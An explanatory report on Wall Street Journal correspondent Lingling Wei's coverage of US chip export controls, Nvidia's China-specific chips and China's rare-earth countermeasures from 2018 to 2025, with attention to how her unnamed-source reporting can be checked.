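# Lingling Wei's reporting on US chip export controls and China's responses

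## Who Lingling Wei is and what her reporting on export controls covers

Lingling Wei is the chief China correspondent of *The Wall Street Journal*. She writes about how Chinese leaders run the economy and deal with the United States. Since the first Trump administration, she has also covered the long dispute over export controls, which are rules that ban the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a government licence for it. The US government has used them to keep advanced semiconductors from Chinese companies, and the Chinese government has responded with controls on metals that American factories need. Much of her original reporting describes what officials on both sides said in private while they were deciding what to do.

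Wei grew up in China and studied journalism at Fudan University in Shanghai in the 1990s. She then worked in the city for a subsidiary of the state-run *China Daily*. In a Hoover Institution (2026) interview for the podcast *China Considered*, she said that her stories about laid-off textile workers never ran because editors disliked that kind of reporting. She left for New York University in 1999. According to The Wire China's profile *Lingling Wei*, she earned a master's degree in journalism there in 2000, worked for Dow Jones Newswires and joined the Journal in 2008, at first covering property. Chinese regulations bar Chinese citizens from writing for foreign news organisations. She said on the USC U.S.-China Institute's podcast *Holding China Accountable* that this was why she became an American citizen in late 2010. She went to Beijing for the Journal the following spring.

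The new passport also meant that China could expel her. In March 2020 the Chinese government expelled American journalists who worked for the Journal, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, citing American expulsions of Chinese journalists. Wei told the China scholar Elizabeth Economy in the Hoover Institution interview that she later heard officials had singled her out for her critical coverage of China's economy and debts, and for her and her colleagues' scoops on the trade talks. She has worked from New York since May 2020 and writes the Journal's China newsletter. She and her colleague Bob Davis wrote *Superpower Showdown*, a book on the trade war.

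### Reporting on Beijing from New York

Wei's Chinese background both helped and hindered her in Beijing. Officials who had agreed to meet the Journal expected a white American and asked whether she was the translator. Some press officers thought a reporter from China owed the country sympathy. But she told the USC U.S.-China Institute that officials also worried less about meeting her because onlookers would not take her for a foreigner, which helped her gain access to the government.

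She cannot work that way from New York, and American papers have since lost more staff in China. In February 2026, China expelled Vivian Wang of *The New York Times* over a newspaper event with Taiwan's president, though she had no part in interviewing him, as Ryan General reported in *AAJA condemns China expulsion of NY Times reporter Vivian Wang* (2026).

Wei relies partly on inference from public signs. When a senior figure misses a meeting that nobody normally misses, she starts making calls. The rest of her information comes from people, most of whom she does not name. In the Hoover interview alone, she drew on a senior Chinese policy adviser, a well-known Chinese economist, and contacts in both countries "who have talked to Chinese officials". Those contacts can give only second-hand accounts, which newspaper readers cannot always tell from first-hand ones because a phrase like "people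 familiar with the matter" can describe both.

To report the American side of chip export decisions, Wei often shares a byline with colleagues who cover Washington or the chip industry. She has worked with Davis since 2011, and both belonged to the Journal team whose coverage of Trump's trade policy won a New York Press Club award in 2019. With reporters on both sides, the Journal can compare Chinese and American accounts of a negotiation. Outsiders cannot tell which reporter obtained which fact in a joint story, so everyone who signed it has to share the credit.

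Wei tries to keep what she has reported apart from what she thinks. Economy asked her why the White House had reversed course and let Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, sell fairly advanced products to China. Wei began with the company's lobbying, which the Journal had covered and other reporters could confirm or refute. She then gave a hedged opinion of Trump, saying that he did not seem interested in the technical case for the controls and that "one can argue he might be easily persuaded".

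### The Zhang Youxia story

Wei's most detailed public account of her methods concerns Gen. Zhang Youxia rather than chips. Until January 2026, Zhang ranked second only to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in the military command.

Rumours that Zhang was under investigation had circulated for a couple of weeks among China watchers overseas. Wei and her colleagues began digging after he missed a study session that Xi led in mid-January. She told the Hoover Institution that they had the story "nailed down" by Friday 23 January, but she asked her editors to wait and publish if Zhang also missed the coming meeting of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. That night they sent questions to the defence ministry. The ministry announced the investigation the next afternoon, before the Journal had published its scoop.

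The Journal was the first to report on a briefing that senior officers had attended that Saturday morning. The Wire China (2026) listed the headline as "China's Top General Accused of Giving Nuclear Secrets to U.S." The Journal cited unidentified people familiar with the briefing. According to The Star's summary, *Top China general accused of leaking nuclear secrets to US, WSJ says* (2026), Zhang was accused of leaking core technical data on China's nuclear weapons, forming political cliques, and taking bribes for official acts, including promoting an officer to defence minister.

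Specialists immediately doubted the nuclear allegation. Neil Thomas, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked how Zhang could have done it. Quillette's *The Fall of Zhang Youxia* (2026) noted that the state monitors a general's communications, that others sit in on all his meetings, and that the party's separate compartments would probably have kept such data from him. Bill Bishop, in *Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli case* (2026), an issue of his China newsletter, warned that what leaders tell their own officials is not always true. He thought the charge might be useful internally because it portrayed Zhang as an agent of the main enemy, and so as worse than a corrupt officer. The activist Zhou Fengsuo wrote that the article read "more like disinformation than genuine reporting".

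Wei did not answer these critics by name, but she came closest to a reply in her remarks to Economy, recorded on 31 January. She said that the Journal had not independently verified any of the allegations. She added that the article had warned that internal messaging often does not reflect the full motives for a political action, and she asked readers to take it as "one data point". She stood by the claim that leaders had made these accusations to senior officers.

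That is a fair answer to Thomas and Bishop, because a newspaper can accurately report that leaders made a false accusation. It is a weaker answer to Zhou, because an accurate story about the briefing would still have served anyone in the party who wanted the nuclear charge in the Western press. The headline also left out the caution, so people who read only the headline saw just the charge.

The party published its own findings eight months later. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported that Zhang and a second general, Liu Zhenli, had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the party and helped others win promotion in return for huge bribes. The leadership sent the cases to military prosecutors. In October the party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsions, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched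 problems* (2026).

The official account also includes the cliques and bribes that the Journal reported. This only slightly supports the Journal's sources, since both are common charges in Chinese purges and a well-informed guesser might have named them. Neither Xinhua nor the fuller quotations from the official documents in The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) mentioned nuclear secrets. A government might well keep that charge out of a public statement whether it believed the charge or had made it up for an audience of officers, so the allegation is no better established than it was in January.

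### What a reader can check

Stories that rest on unnamed sources are "by their very nature, hard to verify", as the SOAS China Institute's *America's alarm over China's military modernisation* (2021) said of a *Financial Times* report on Chinese warheads. Readers can check a story's dates, see whether an announcement it predicted came, and look for a second news organisation with its own sources. Outlets that only repeat the story do not count as a second source. For example, The Star and The Times of Israel's *China's top general accused of leaking nuclear weapons secrets to US* both carried the nuclear allegation, but took it from the Journal.

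Outsiders cannot find out who the sources were, whether they had first-hand knowledge, whether two of them were repeating the same colleague, or what they hoped to gain by talking. Later events do not always show whether a report was accurate. If the Journal reports that officials are considering a ban and no ban follows, they may still have been considering one at the time.

Reporting on export controls is easier to check than reporting on military purges. Governments generally publish licensing rules because companies cannot follow rules they have never seen. Publicly traded companies disclose large losses of sales, and customs offices count shipments. When Wei reports that a rule is coming, readers can eventually check her account against the published text. Chinese regulators also steer companies through private instructions, which leave less evidence. Documents seldom show who changed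 the president's mind or why Xi approved a measure, so the accuracy of her stories on those points depends on her sources.

### The rules, the chips and the metals

The US Commerce Department runs the export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. A company that wants to ship such an item must work out whether it needs a licence, which depends on what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and how they will use it. The department can grant the licence, grant it with conditions or refuse it, and for some buyers it declares in advance that it will normally refuse.

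The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled US technology only under licence. For many of them, the requirement covers even ordinary items that American firms could send to other companies without a licence. The department can still issue licences, so a listing is not a complete ban, and its severity in practice depends on how many the department issues.

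A listed company might try to avoid these controls by ordering from a factory outside the United States. American controls apply to goods exported from the country and to foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, but a chip made in Taiwan may contain no American parts. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Suppose a Chinese company designs a processor and orders it from a Taiwanese manufacturer that uses American machines. If the rule covers that product and that customer, the manufacturer needs a licence from Washington before it can deliver. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment or software, so the rule lets the US government restrict sales of chips that never enter the United States.

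Such a restriction affects AI developers more than most buyers of electronics. Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers repeatedly until the model's output improves. This takes so much arithmetic that developers spread it across thousands of AI chips running in parallel for weeks or months. A chip's usefulness for this work depends on how many calculations it performs each second and how fast it can fetch data from memory and exchange results with other chips. A developer with weaker chips can buy more of them, but it then pays for more electricity and cabling, and the chips spend more time idle until results arrive from other chips. The expense continues after training because the finished model also uses computing power for every answer it gives.

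China's counterpart to this power is its dominance in rare earths, seventeen metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. They are more abundant than gold, and many countries, including the United States, have deposits, but extracting and processing them is costly and dirty. *China has a powerful card to play*, an April 2025 CNN report by Gan and Liu, cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China accounts for 61 per cent of the world's mined output and 92 per cent of the processing. Other countries therefore mine 39 per cent but process only 8, which suggests that most of their ore goes through Chinese plants.

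The rare-earth trade is small compared with the chip trade. But rare-earth magnets make it possible to build small, efficient motors, and manufacturers use them in phones, cars, jet engines, MRI scanners, F-35 fighters and nuclear-powered submarines. A factory that runs out of them may have to stop, even if it has everything else it needs. Economy argued to Wei that the Trump administration assumed it had more leverage because Americans buy far more from China than the Chinese buy from America, and that it overlooked the goods for which the United States has a single main supplier. According to the US Geological Survey, 70 per cent of American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals between 2020 and 2023 came from China.

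A licence requirement turns that share into leverage because it lets Chinese officials decide which foreign customers get their metals and how long they wait. China had used this dependence before, in 2010, when it halted shipments to Japan for nearly two months over a territorial dispute. American companies used to make these magnets but stopped as cheaper Chinese ones arrived, so the United States could weaken China's position partly by recovering a skill it once had. Gan and Liu reported that the Defense Department had awarded more than $439 million since 2020 to rebuild a domestic supply chain, aiming to cover all American defence needs by 2027. They expected the wider effort to take years to meet industry's demand.

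## 2018 to 2024: Huawei, Biden's chip rules and China's first mineral controls

In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, for seven years. ZTE had violated sanctions against Iran and North Korea, settled with the US government and then broken the settlement. The company bought many of its components in the United States. According to GZERO Media's *High-Tech Acrobatics*, the ban left ZTE close to collapse and apparently surprised Trump.

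Within a month Trump was bargaining over the penalty. On 13 May he tweeted that he and Xi were working on a way for ZTE to get "back into business, fast". The next day Wei and Davis (2018) reported in *U.S., China Discussing Deal on ZTE, Agricultural Tariffs* that the two governments were discussing relief for ZTE together with Chinese tariffs on American farm goods. By 22 May the governments had the outline of a deal. Wei and Davis (2018) reported in *U.S., China Agree on Outline to Settle ZTE Controversy* that China had offered to remove tariffs on billions of dollars of farm products, though one of their sources denied that the White House had offered anything in exchange. According to the Benton Institute's summary of the story, ZTE would have to change its management and board and might pay a large fine.

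The ZTE part of the outline went ahead. The economist David Dollar, in *Trump throws ZTE a lifeline as part of broader China strategy*, described terms that included a further $1 billion fine and $400 million in escrow, and the Commerce Department lifted the ban in July. But the tariff part failed, and that same month the two governments imposed new tariffs on each other. China's covered soybeans, among other goods.

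The ZTE episode set a precedent for Trump's negotiations over Nvidia's H20 chip seven years later, in 2025. Some former officials objected to those negotiations, saying that Washington had traditionally refused to bargain over export controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

### What *Superpower Showdown* says went wrong

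*Superpower Showdown*, which Davis and Wei published in June 2020, describes two governments that both wanted a quick settlement but kept escalating. In the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Bob Davis and Lingling Wei* (2020), Wei said that Chinese leaders at first thought Trump's offensive was purely about trade. Liu He, the vice premier in charge of the talks, flew to Washington in early 2018 and offered to carry out existing commercial deals and open negotiations on a free trade agreement. Beijing considered the offer unprecedented, but it "barely registered with the Americans".

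Beijing had also misjudged American companies, which had long been its strongest lobby in Washington. Chinese leaders assumed that few of them could afford to leave such a large market, and kept adding demands. They realised too late how many of these allies they had lost.

The most damaging mistake in the book came in April 2019, when the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, considered a draft agreement. It required China to change specific laws by set dates or face tariffs. Wei said in *Lingling Wei on How the Trade War Led to Superpower Conflict* (Coe, 2020) that three members voted no and three gave tepid support, which left the decision to Xi. He rejected the draft because he thought that China's economy was recovering and that America's looked weak, and he did not want rivals to accuse him of kowtowing. In Wei's account, nobody in the leadership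 foresaw how badly Washington would take it.

Outsiders cannot check that vote because the committee publishes no minutes. A source who knew the count must have been in the room or heard it from someone who was. The outcome is better supported, since American officials complained publicly that China had gone back on agreed provisions.

Davis and Wei found that the American negotiators had no common goal. Trump wanted China to buy more. His trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, wanted China to stop pressing American companies to hand over technology, and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin worried about the stock market. The Lowy Institute's *Book review* put it more bluntly, saying the Chinese had no idea who was in charge in Washington, "and neither did Trump". The Chinese negotiators courted Mnuchin, and in the "Phase One" agreement of January 2020 they gave each man a little of what he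 wanted, though most of it was purchases. Davis pointed out to the China Leadership Monitor that Beijing could meet the purchase targets only by giving orders to state-owned companies, which would strengthen the state sector that Lighthizer was trying to curb.

### Huawei as a condition for a truce

In May 2019, after Xi rejected the draft, the Trump administration put Huawei and dozens of its affiliates on the Entity List, citing national security. Huawei was China's leading telecommunications company and, unlike ZTE, had become a symbol of Chinese technology. Wei said this pressure helped persuade Chinese leaders that the dispute went beyond trade.

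They still tried to settle it in the trade talks. Trump and Xi were due to meet on 29 June at the Group of 20 summit in Osaka. Two days earlier, Wei and Davis (2019) reported Xi's terms in *China to Insist U.S. Lifts Huawei Ban as Part of Trade Truce*, citing Chinese officials who knew the plan. The United States would have to end the Huawei ban, lift all its punitive tariffs and stop asking China to buy more than it had offered the previous December.

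Xi resumed the talks without getting these terms. Trump postponed further tariffs but kept the existing ones, and announced that China would buy large amounts of farm goods. He also said that American companies could sell to Huawei again, but his economic adviser Larry Kudlow then told reporters that Huawei would stay on the Entity List (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Either Beijing had retreated or its "preconditions" had been an opening bid. The officials who described them to the Journal on the eve of the summit had good reason to make them sound firm.

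Trump's concession did not take effect until October, when he approved licences for a select few companies to sell Huawei "nonsensitive goods", according to The New York Times' *Trump Green-Lights Some Sales to Huawei* (2019). In May 2020 his administration tightened the controls again, extending the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei. The Commerce Department still approved exports worth more than $100 billion to Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, between November 2020 and April 2021, according to congressional figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. That figure is the value of what the licences permitted, and companies may have shipped much less.

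### The blacklist Beijing kept in a drawer

Within weeks of the Huawei listing, China's commerce ministry had promised its own blacklist, the "unreliable entity list". Foreign companies on it could lose the right to trade with China or invest there. But the ministry named no companies, and in October 2019 Reuters reported, in *China publication of unreliable entities list depends on Sino-US trade talks*, that better US-China relations would make publication less likely.

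The ministry released detailed rules in September 2020, 16 months after announcing the list, according to VOA's *China releases details its own unreliable entity list*. On 21 September the Journal reported that a group under Vice Premier Hu Chunhua had sped up work on the names and that Cisco, an American rival of Huawei, was likely to be among them. Senior officials disagreed about when to publish the list. Liu He was among those who wanted to wait until after the American election, because publication might provoke harsher measures against Chinese companies, according to Asia Business Daily's account of the story. Reuters' *Chinese leaders split over releasing blacklist of US companies* (2020) and investingLive's *Cisco likely to be on the list* summarised the story without naming the reporter, so this report credits the newspaper.

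China chose caution and did not blacklist Cisco before the election. By April 2023 it had listed only two American companies, Lockheed Martin and a unit of Raytheon. Both were defence contractors that did little business in China, so listing them had almost no effect on Chinese buyers.

### How the 2022 and 2023 rules worked

A company can get around controls that name it by changing its name or owner. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a government-backed consortium and reportedly moved some of its research teams there. The Commerce Department never listed Honor, which went back to buying American technology.

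In October 2022 the Biden administration added controls on exports to all of China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Whether a product was restricted depended on what it could do. The administration also extended the foreign direct product rule so that foreign factories could not supply the restricted products instead. It then negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the most important chip machinery, to bring their controls closer to its own.

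Under the 2022 rule, an AI chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two tests. The first was a performance score, with a threshold of 4,800. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length (the number of binary digits) of the numbers it worked with. Chips generally work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length corrects for that. The second test was whether the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

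Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold. Its connection runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both tests and needed a licence, as did the much faster H100. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same score as the A100 but a connection of only 400 gigabytes per second. That was too slow to meet the second test, so Nvidia could sell the A800 in China without a licence. The company modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

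The slower connection did not affect buyers who used a single A800. It mattered in large clusters, though engineers could work around some of the delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its AI language model.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to restrict a chip. This brought the A800 and the H800 under the controls. The department also began to consider performance density, the score divided by the chip's area. Otherwise, a manufacturer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones that each stayed under the limit. Other provisions required licences for certain work done anywhere in the world for companies headquartered in China.

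Nvidia announced the H20 the following month. It had fewer processing cores than the H100, and so a lower score under the rule, which measured arithmetic but not memory speed. But it kept very fast memory. A chip running a finished AI model spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so the H20 was better suited to this work than its score suggested. Washington restricted sales of this type of memory to China in December 2024, but did not require a licence for the H20 until 2025.

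Companies can use precise thresholds to work out what they may sell, and chip designers can use them to keep new chips within the limits. The Congressional Research Service adds that the department took a long time to write each rule and often signalled its plans in advance, which may have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

### Retaliation that would not hurt China more

On 4 April 2023, AP's *U.S. computer chip controls threaten China's tech ambitions* reported that Chinese leaders were "struggling to figure out how to retaliate without hurting their own ambitions" in AI and telecoms. The same day, the Journal published a story by Wei and her colleague Asa Fitch about one way of retaliating. DP Tribune's *China's new tech weapon* reprints the text without a byline, but the Congressional Research Service cites the story under both names.

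Large mergers need approval from every major market in which the companies do business. China's approval was required, for instance, when two merging companies each had more than $117 million a year in revenue there, even if neither was Chinese. Wei and Fitch reported that the antitrust regulator was slowing its reviews of American acquisitions. In some cases it asked companies to promise to sell in China whatever they sold elsewhere, a promise that American law might forbid a chip company to keep. People close to the process said that officials regarded the reviews as a subtle form of pressure that did China little harm, whereas wider use of the blacklist might lose China more foreign technology. The officials also had a personal incentive, since Xi judged his subordinates partly by how well they fought Western sanctions.

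The practice was older than the headline suggested. Wei and Davis had noted in May 2018 that a Chinese ministry was holding up several multibillion-dollar deals. The 2023 story is one of the easier ones to check against events. Intel was waiting for permission to buy Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli chipmaker, and gave up later that year after an 18-month delay, according to ITIF's *China Blocks Tech Acquisitions to Weaken America. The US Shouldn't Follow Suit* (2026). In October 2023, shares in the software company VMware fell about 9 per cent in one day amid fears that the new American chip rules would lead China to withhold approval of Broadcom's $61 billion purchase of the company, as Fortune (2023) reported. The Chinese regulator approved the deal in November, so worsening relations did not automatically block a merger.

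Wei and Fitch also mentioned that China had just opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American memory chip maker. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that Micron's products had failed the review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Micron was a safer target than Nvidia because Chinese customers could get memory chips from South Korean and domestic suppliers.

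Mineral controls suited Beijing even better because China was the seller. In July 2023, days before US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen visited Beijing, the government announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, telecommunications equipment and electric vehicles. State media and a policy adviser called the move "just a start", according to The Jakarta Post's *China's Xi urges greater innovation amid tech curbs from US* (2023). China added controls on some types of graphite, a battery material, that autumn as Washington tightened its chip rules, and on antimony, a metal with military uses, in 2024. Many observers took the first of these controls for an attempt to make the White House withdraw its own (Fortune, 2024), but it did not do so.

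In early December 2024, the Biden administration restricted advanced memory and more chipmaking equipment, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. DW's *What China gains from ban on rare mineral exports to US* (2024) reports that China's commerce ministry responded within days by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China's earlier licence rules, unlike this ban, had applied to buyers in every country. China's antitrust regulator also opened an investigation into Nvidia. When it approved an acquisition by Nvidia in 2020, the regulator had required the company to keep supplying Chinese customers, the kind of promise that Wei and Fitch had described.

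The ban changed little for antimony. Shipments from China had already fallen 97 per cent since licensing began in September, and prices had risen 200 per cent, according to CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that Beijing had picked niche metals to hurt particular strategic industries without disrupting world commodity markets, and expected rare earths to be among the next targets.

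### Xi's preparations for Trump's return

Retaliation was of little use to China unless it could eventually do without American chips. In 2020 Wei had called the government's spending on laboratories, universities and companies China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred American science in 1957. She doubted that money alone would work. Billions of dollars had gone into chip development, much of it into wasteful projects, and Chinese chip design still trailed that of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Xi kept to the policy, and in February 2023 he told the Politburo that China needed stronger basic research to become self-reliant, according to state media reports cited in TechCentral's *Xi calls for Chinese tech self-reliance amid US tension* (2023).

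Just before Trump took office again, *Xi Sticks to His Guns As Economy Teeters* (Wei, 2024) described a China with heavy debts, a property bust and consumer confidence near a record low. Xi still believed that the United States was in decline, according to people close to decision-making in Beijing. He was building a supply chain to make whatever China needed, including semiconductors, so that the country could withstand a longer conflict. Many economists thought he was neglecting consumers to do so. On this account, Xi accepted slower growth to depend less on Washington, which helps explain why American controls did not push him towards concessions.

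She also reported that his government was drawing up plans to answer any new Trump tariffs by restricting raw materials that American companies needed for chips, car engines and defence products. The method was already known by 24 December, three weeks after the metals ban, and Advisor Perspectives (2024) had described that ban and the Nvidia investigation as a preview of a second trade war. Wei added that her sources expected China to use its next mineral controls against tariffs, whereas it had timed the recent ones to answer limits on chips. In April 2025, China responded to tariffs with controls on rare earths.

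## 2025: chips and rare earths in one negotiation

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, China's commerce ministry began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and related products. TrendForce, a market research firm, lists the seven as samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Carmakers depend on dysprosium and terbium, according to S&P Global (2025). Exporters needed a separate licence for every shipment, and applications soon piled up. China's total exports of rare-earth magnets fell below 1,750 tons in May, according to Caixin Global (2025). In June, Ford had to temporarily stop a production line in Chicago.

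Wei told the Hoover Institution that these controls were an "inflection point" in relations with the second Trump administration. Chinese leaders had been tentative during the first trade war, but by 2025, in her view, they saw China as America's equal and were no longer afraid to use their most powerful trade weapon.

### The six-month licences

Negotiators met in Geneva in May and agreed to scale back the trade war for 90 days. China promised to suspend or cancel the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. But the rare-earth rule covered buyers in every country, and China-US Focus noted that Beijing would keep its permit system and that neither government had said when shipments would resume. American buyers would still need licenses, though they could hope for faster approval.

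The two sides met again in London on 9 and 10 June. In *China Puts Six-Month Limit on Its Ease of Rare-Earth Export Licenses*, Wei, Schwartz and Bade (2025) reported in the Journal on 11 June that China would start approving applications from American companies, but that licences for US carmakers and manufacturers would last only six months. In exchange, American negotiators had agreed to relax recent restrictions on selling China jet engines, engine parts and ethane, a gas used to make plastics. InvestingLive pointed out that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not mentioned a time limit when he spoke publicly after the talks.

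The reporters cited people familiar with the matter for the time limit and the exchange. A person "with direct knowledge" described the timetable for approvals, which depended on Trump and Xi signing off on the framework. People who consult with Chinese officials said China's motive was to keep its hold on the minerals for use in later negotiations. Their account was probably second-hand. The White House declined to comment.

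Reuters reported six-month licences before the Journal did. On 6 June, before the London talks, *China issues rare earth licenses to suppliers of top 3 US automakers* cited two unnamed sources who said that China had granted temporary licences to suppliers of the three largest American carmakers, at least some of them valid for six months. The next day China's commerce ministry confirmed that it had approved some applications, but it did not name the countries or industries (Fortune, 2025). Wei and her colleagues added that the limit would apply to American manufacturers more widely, and they reported what Washington had conceded in return for the licences.

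Later events supported most of this. On 27 June the Chinese commerce ministry said that China would speed up rare-earth exports and that the United States would lift restrictions in return, as Liu and Lu (2025) reported for Caixin Weekly. In July S&P Global also described a six-month arrangement for American carmakers. China had promised to start approvals promptly, but the Journal reported on 26 June that it was still delaying or denying licences, according to Stratfor's *China* (2025). By then China had approved 60 per cent of European car suppliers' applications, up from 25 per cent, but hundreds were still pending, their trade association said in The Sun Malaysia's *China's rare earths are flowing again, but not freely*.

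The claim about Beijing's motive also looked better by the autumn, when China used the minerals again.

### The controls of 9 October and the Busan truce

On 9 October 2025 China adopted its own version of the American foreign direct product rule for rare earths. Companies outside China would need a Chinese licence to export some products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the product's value, or if the maker had used certain Chinese technologies. *China Tightens Rare Earth Export Controls*, a notice from the US National Association of Manufacturers, said that China would generally refuse applications for military uses.

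A German factory selling a $500 motor covered by the rule to an American customer would need Beijing's permission if the motor contained just 50 cents' worth of Chinese rare earths, even if it never passed through China. MERICS's *Rare-earths export controls + Nexperia + Fourth Plenum* called the measures a mirror of Washington's, on a far larger scale. Washington had applied its rule mainly to chips, while China's could have covered motors, magnets and electronics from many more industries. *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025) described these as the strictest rare-earth controls China had imposed.

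China also added five more rare earths to its licensing list, effective 8 November. The rule on foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December.

Shortly before China announced its controls, Washington had extended its Entity List restrictions to the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, according to *China's Long Economic War* (Liu, 2025). Until then, a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. On 10 October, Trump responded to the Chinese controls by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff and limits on software exports (Fortune, 2025).

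Negotiators settled most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, and Trump and Xi approved them in Busan on 30 October. The United States dropped the 100 per cent tariff, eased some existing tariffs and postponed the subsidiary rule for a year. China resumed buying American soybeans. On 7 November it suspended six of its October directives, which Clark Hill's *China Hits “Pause” on Rare-Earth Export Controls* lists by number. Two days later it suspended its 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, initially until 27 November 2026.

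China kept the April licensing requirements, which had caused the shortages. It also kept a ban on exporting any dual-use item (one with both civilian and military uses) to American military users, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The White House said that China had agreed to issue general licences for the metals on the April list. Beijing had not confirmed this when China Briefing's *How Will China’s Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* described the truce.

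Chinese magnet shipments to the United States rose 56 per cent in October, to 656 tons, according to Caixin Global. The truce can explain little of the increase, because Trump and Xi did not meet until the 30th. Shipments had also dropped 29 per cent in September. The two percentages imply about 590 tons in August and 420 in September, so October was only about a tenth above August.

### How the H20 came back and China turned it down

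The same governments had been arguing since April about Nvidia's H20. The Trump administration stopped exports of the chip that month by requiring licences, and Nvidia wrote down billions of dollars. In July the administration reversed itself. It agreed to license H20 sales in China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

Wei has attributed such reversals mainly to lobbying by Nvidia and the rest of the technology industry. Others have pointed to the trade talks. Liu and Lu dated the turning point for Nvidia to the progress made in June, when rare earths were also under discussion, and Fortune (2025) thought that Chinese pressure had probably helped persuade Trump. Both explanations can be true, since wanting rare-earth magnets would have given Trump another reason to listen to Nvidia. Current and former officials told The Wire China (2025) that export controls had "taken a backseat to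 trade negotiations" at the Commerce Department, where tens of thousands of licence applications were stuck. Some of them thought Trump's deal with Nvidia reflected the loss of expert staff at the bodies that used to shape the controls, rather than a deliberate change of strategy.

Lutnick defended the decision on CNBC in mid-July. He called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip and said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Over the following months Chinese regulators asked Nvidia whether the H20 had hidden security flaws and warned Chinese companies about buying it. Nvidia's securities filings show that Chinese customers stopped buying it that summer. By October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips at virtually zero, down from 95 per cent in 2022.

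Elizabeth Economy suggested to Wei that Lutnick's remarks had put the Chinese off, and Wei agreed that the refusal had surprised the White House. The remarks may well have made the chip harder for Chinese officials to accept, but the officials already wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic makers instead. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Wire China that Chinese companies "definitely" wanted a better Nvidia chip and that "the constraint is political".

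### Why Trump did not raise Blackwell with Xi

The better chip under discussion was a scaled-down Blackwell, which news reports called the B30A. Analysts at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that such a chip would match or beat the H20 in processing power and memory speed. Trump had suggested in August that he might allow such a chip. On 29 October he called Blackwell "super-duper" and said he might discuss it with Xi. After their meeting he told reporters, "We're not talking about the Blackwell."

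On 3 November, Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan (2025) reported in the Journal article *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China* that Trump had wanted to raise Huang's request to sell the new generation of chips in China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials told Trump that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centres. Lutnick and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who had both helped lead the trade talks, also opposed the sales. With nearly all his top advisers against the idea, Trump dropped it. The United States was already preparing other concessions in return for rare-earth magnets.

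The sources were "current and former administration officials". Anyone who had already left the government probably heard about the discussion from someone else. Officials who had won the argument also had a motive to describe it, because publicity would make it harder for Trump to change his mind. That is no reason to disbelieve them, but Huang's allies might have given a different account.

Public statements support the outcome the Journal reported. *Nvidia chief still hopes to sell Blackwell chips to China* (Hawkins and Xiao, 2025), published by Bloomberg, had already reported that many American officials feared Trump would let China have the chips, and quoted Greer as saying that Blackwell sales were not "on the table right now". Trump said on 2 November that Nvidia's most advanced chips would be reserved for American companies. On 4 November, the day after the Journal's story appeared,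 his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the administration was not interested in selling Blackwell to China "at this time". The Information then reported that the White House would also block the scaled-down version, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*.

None of these statements confirms that the advisers changed Trump's mind. Another possible reason for his silence is that China was cool towards Nvidia, and a chip that Beijing might refuse was of limited use in a bargain. Trump told reporters he had said to Xi that the matter was "really between you and Nvidia". Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025) cited two people familiar with the Chinese market who doubted that Beijing would soon change its stance on Nvidia's chips. One of them thought a scaled-down Blackwell might still interest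 the Chinese.

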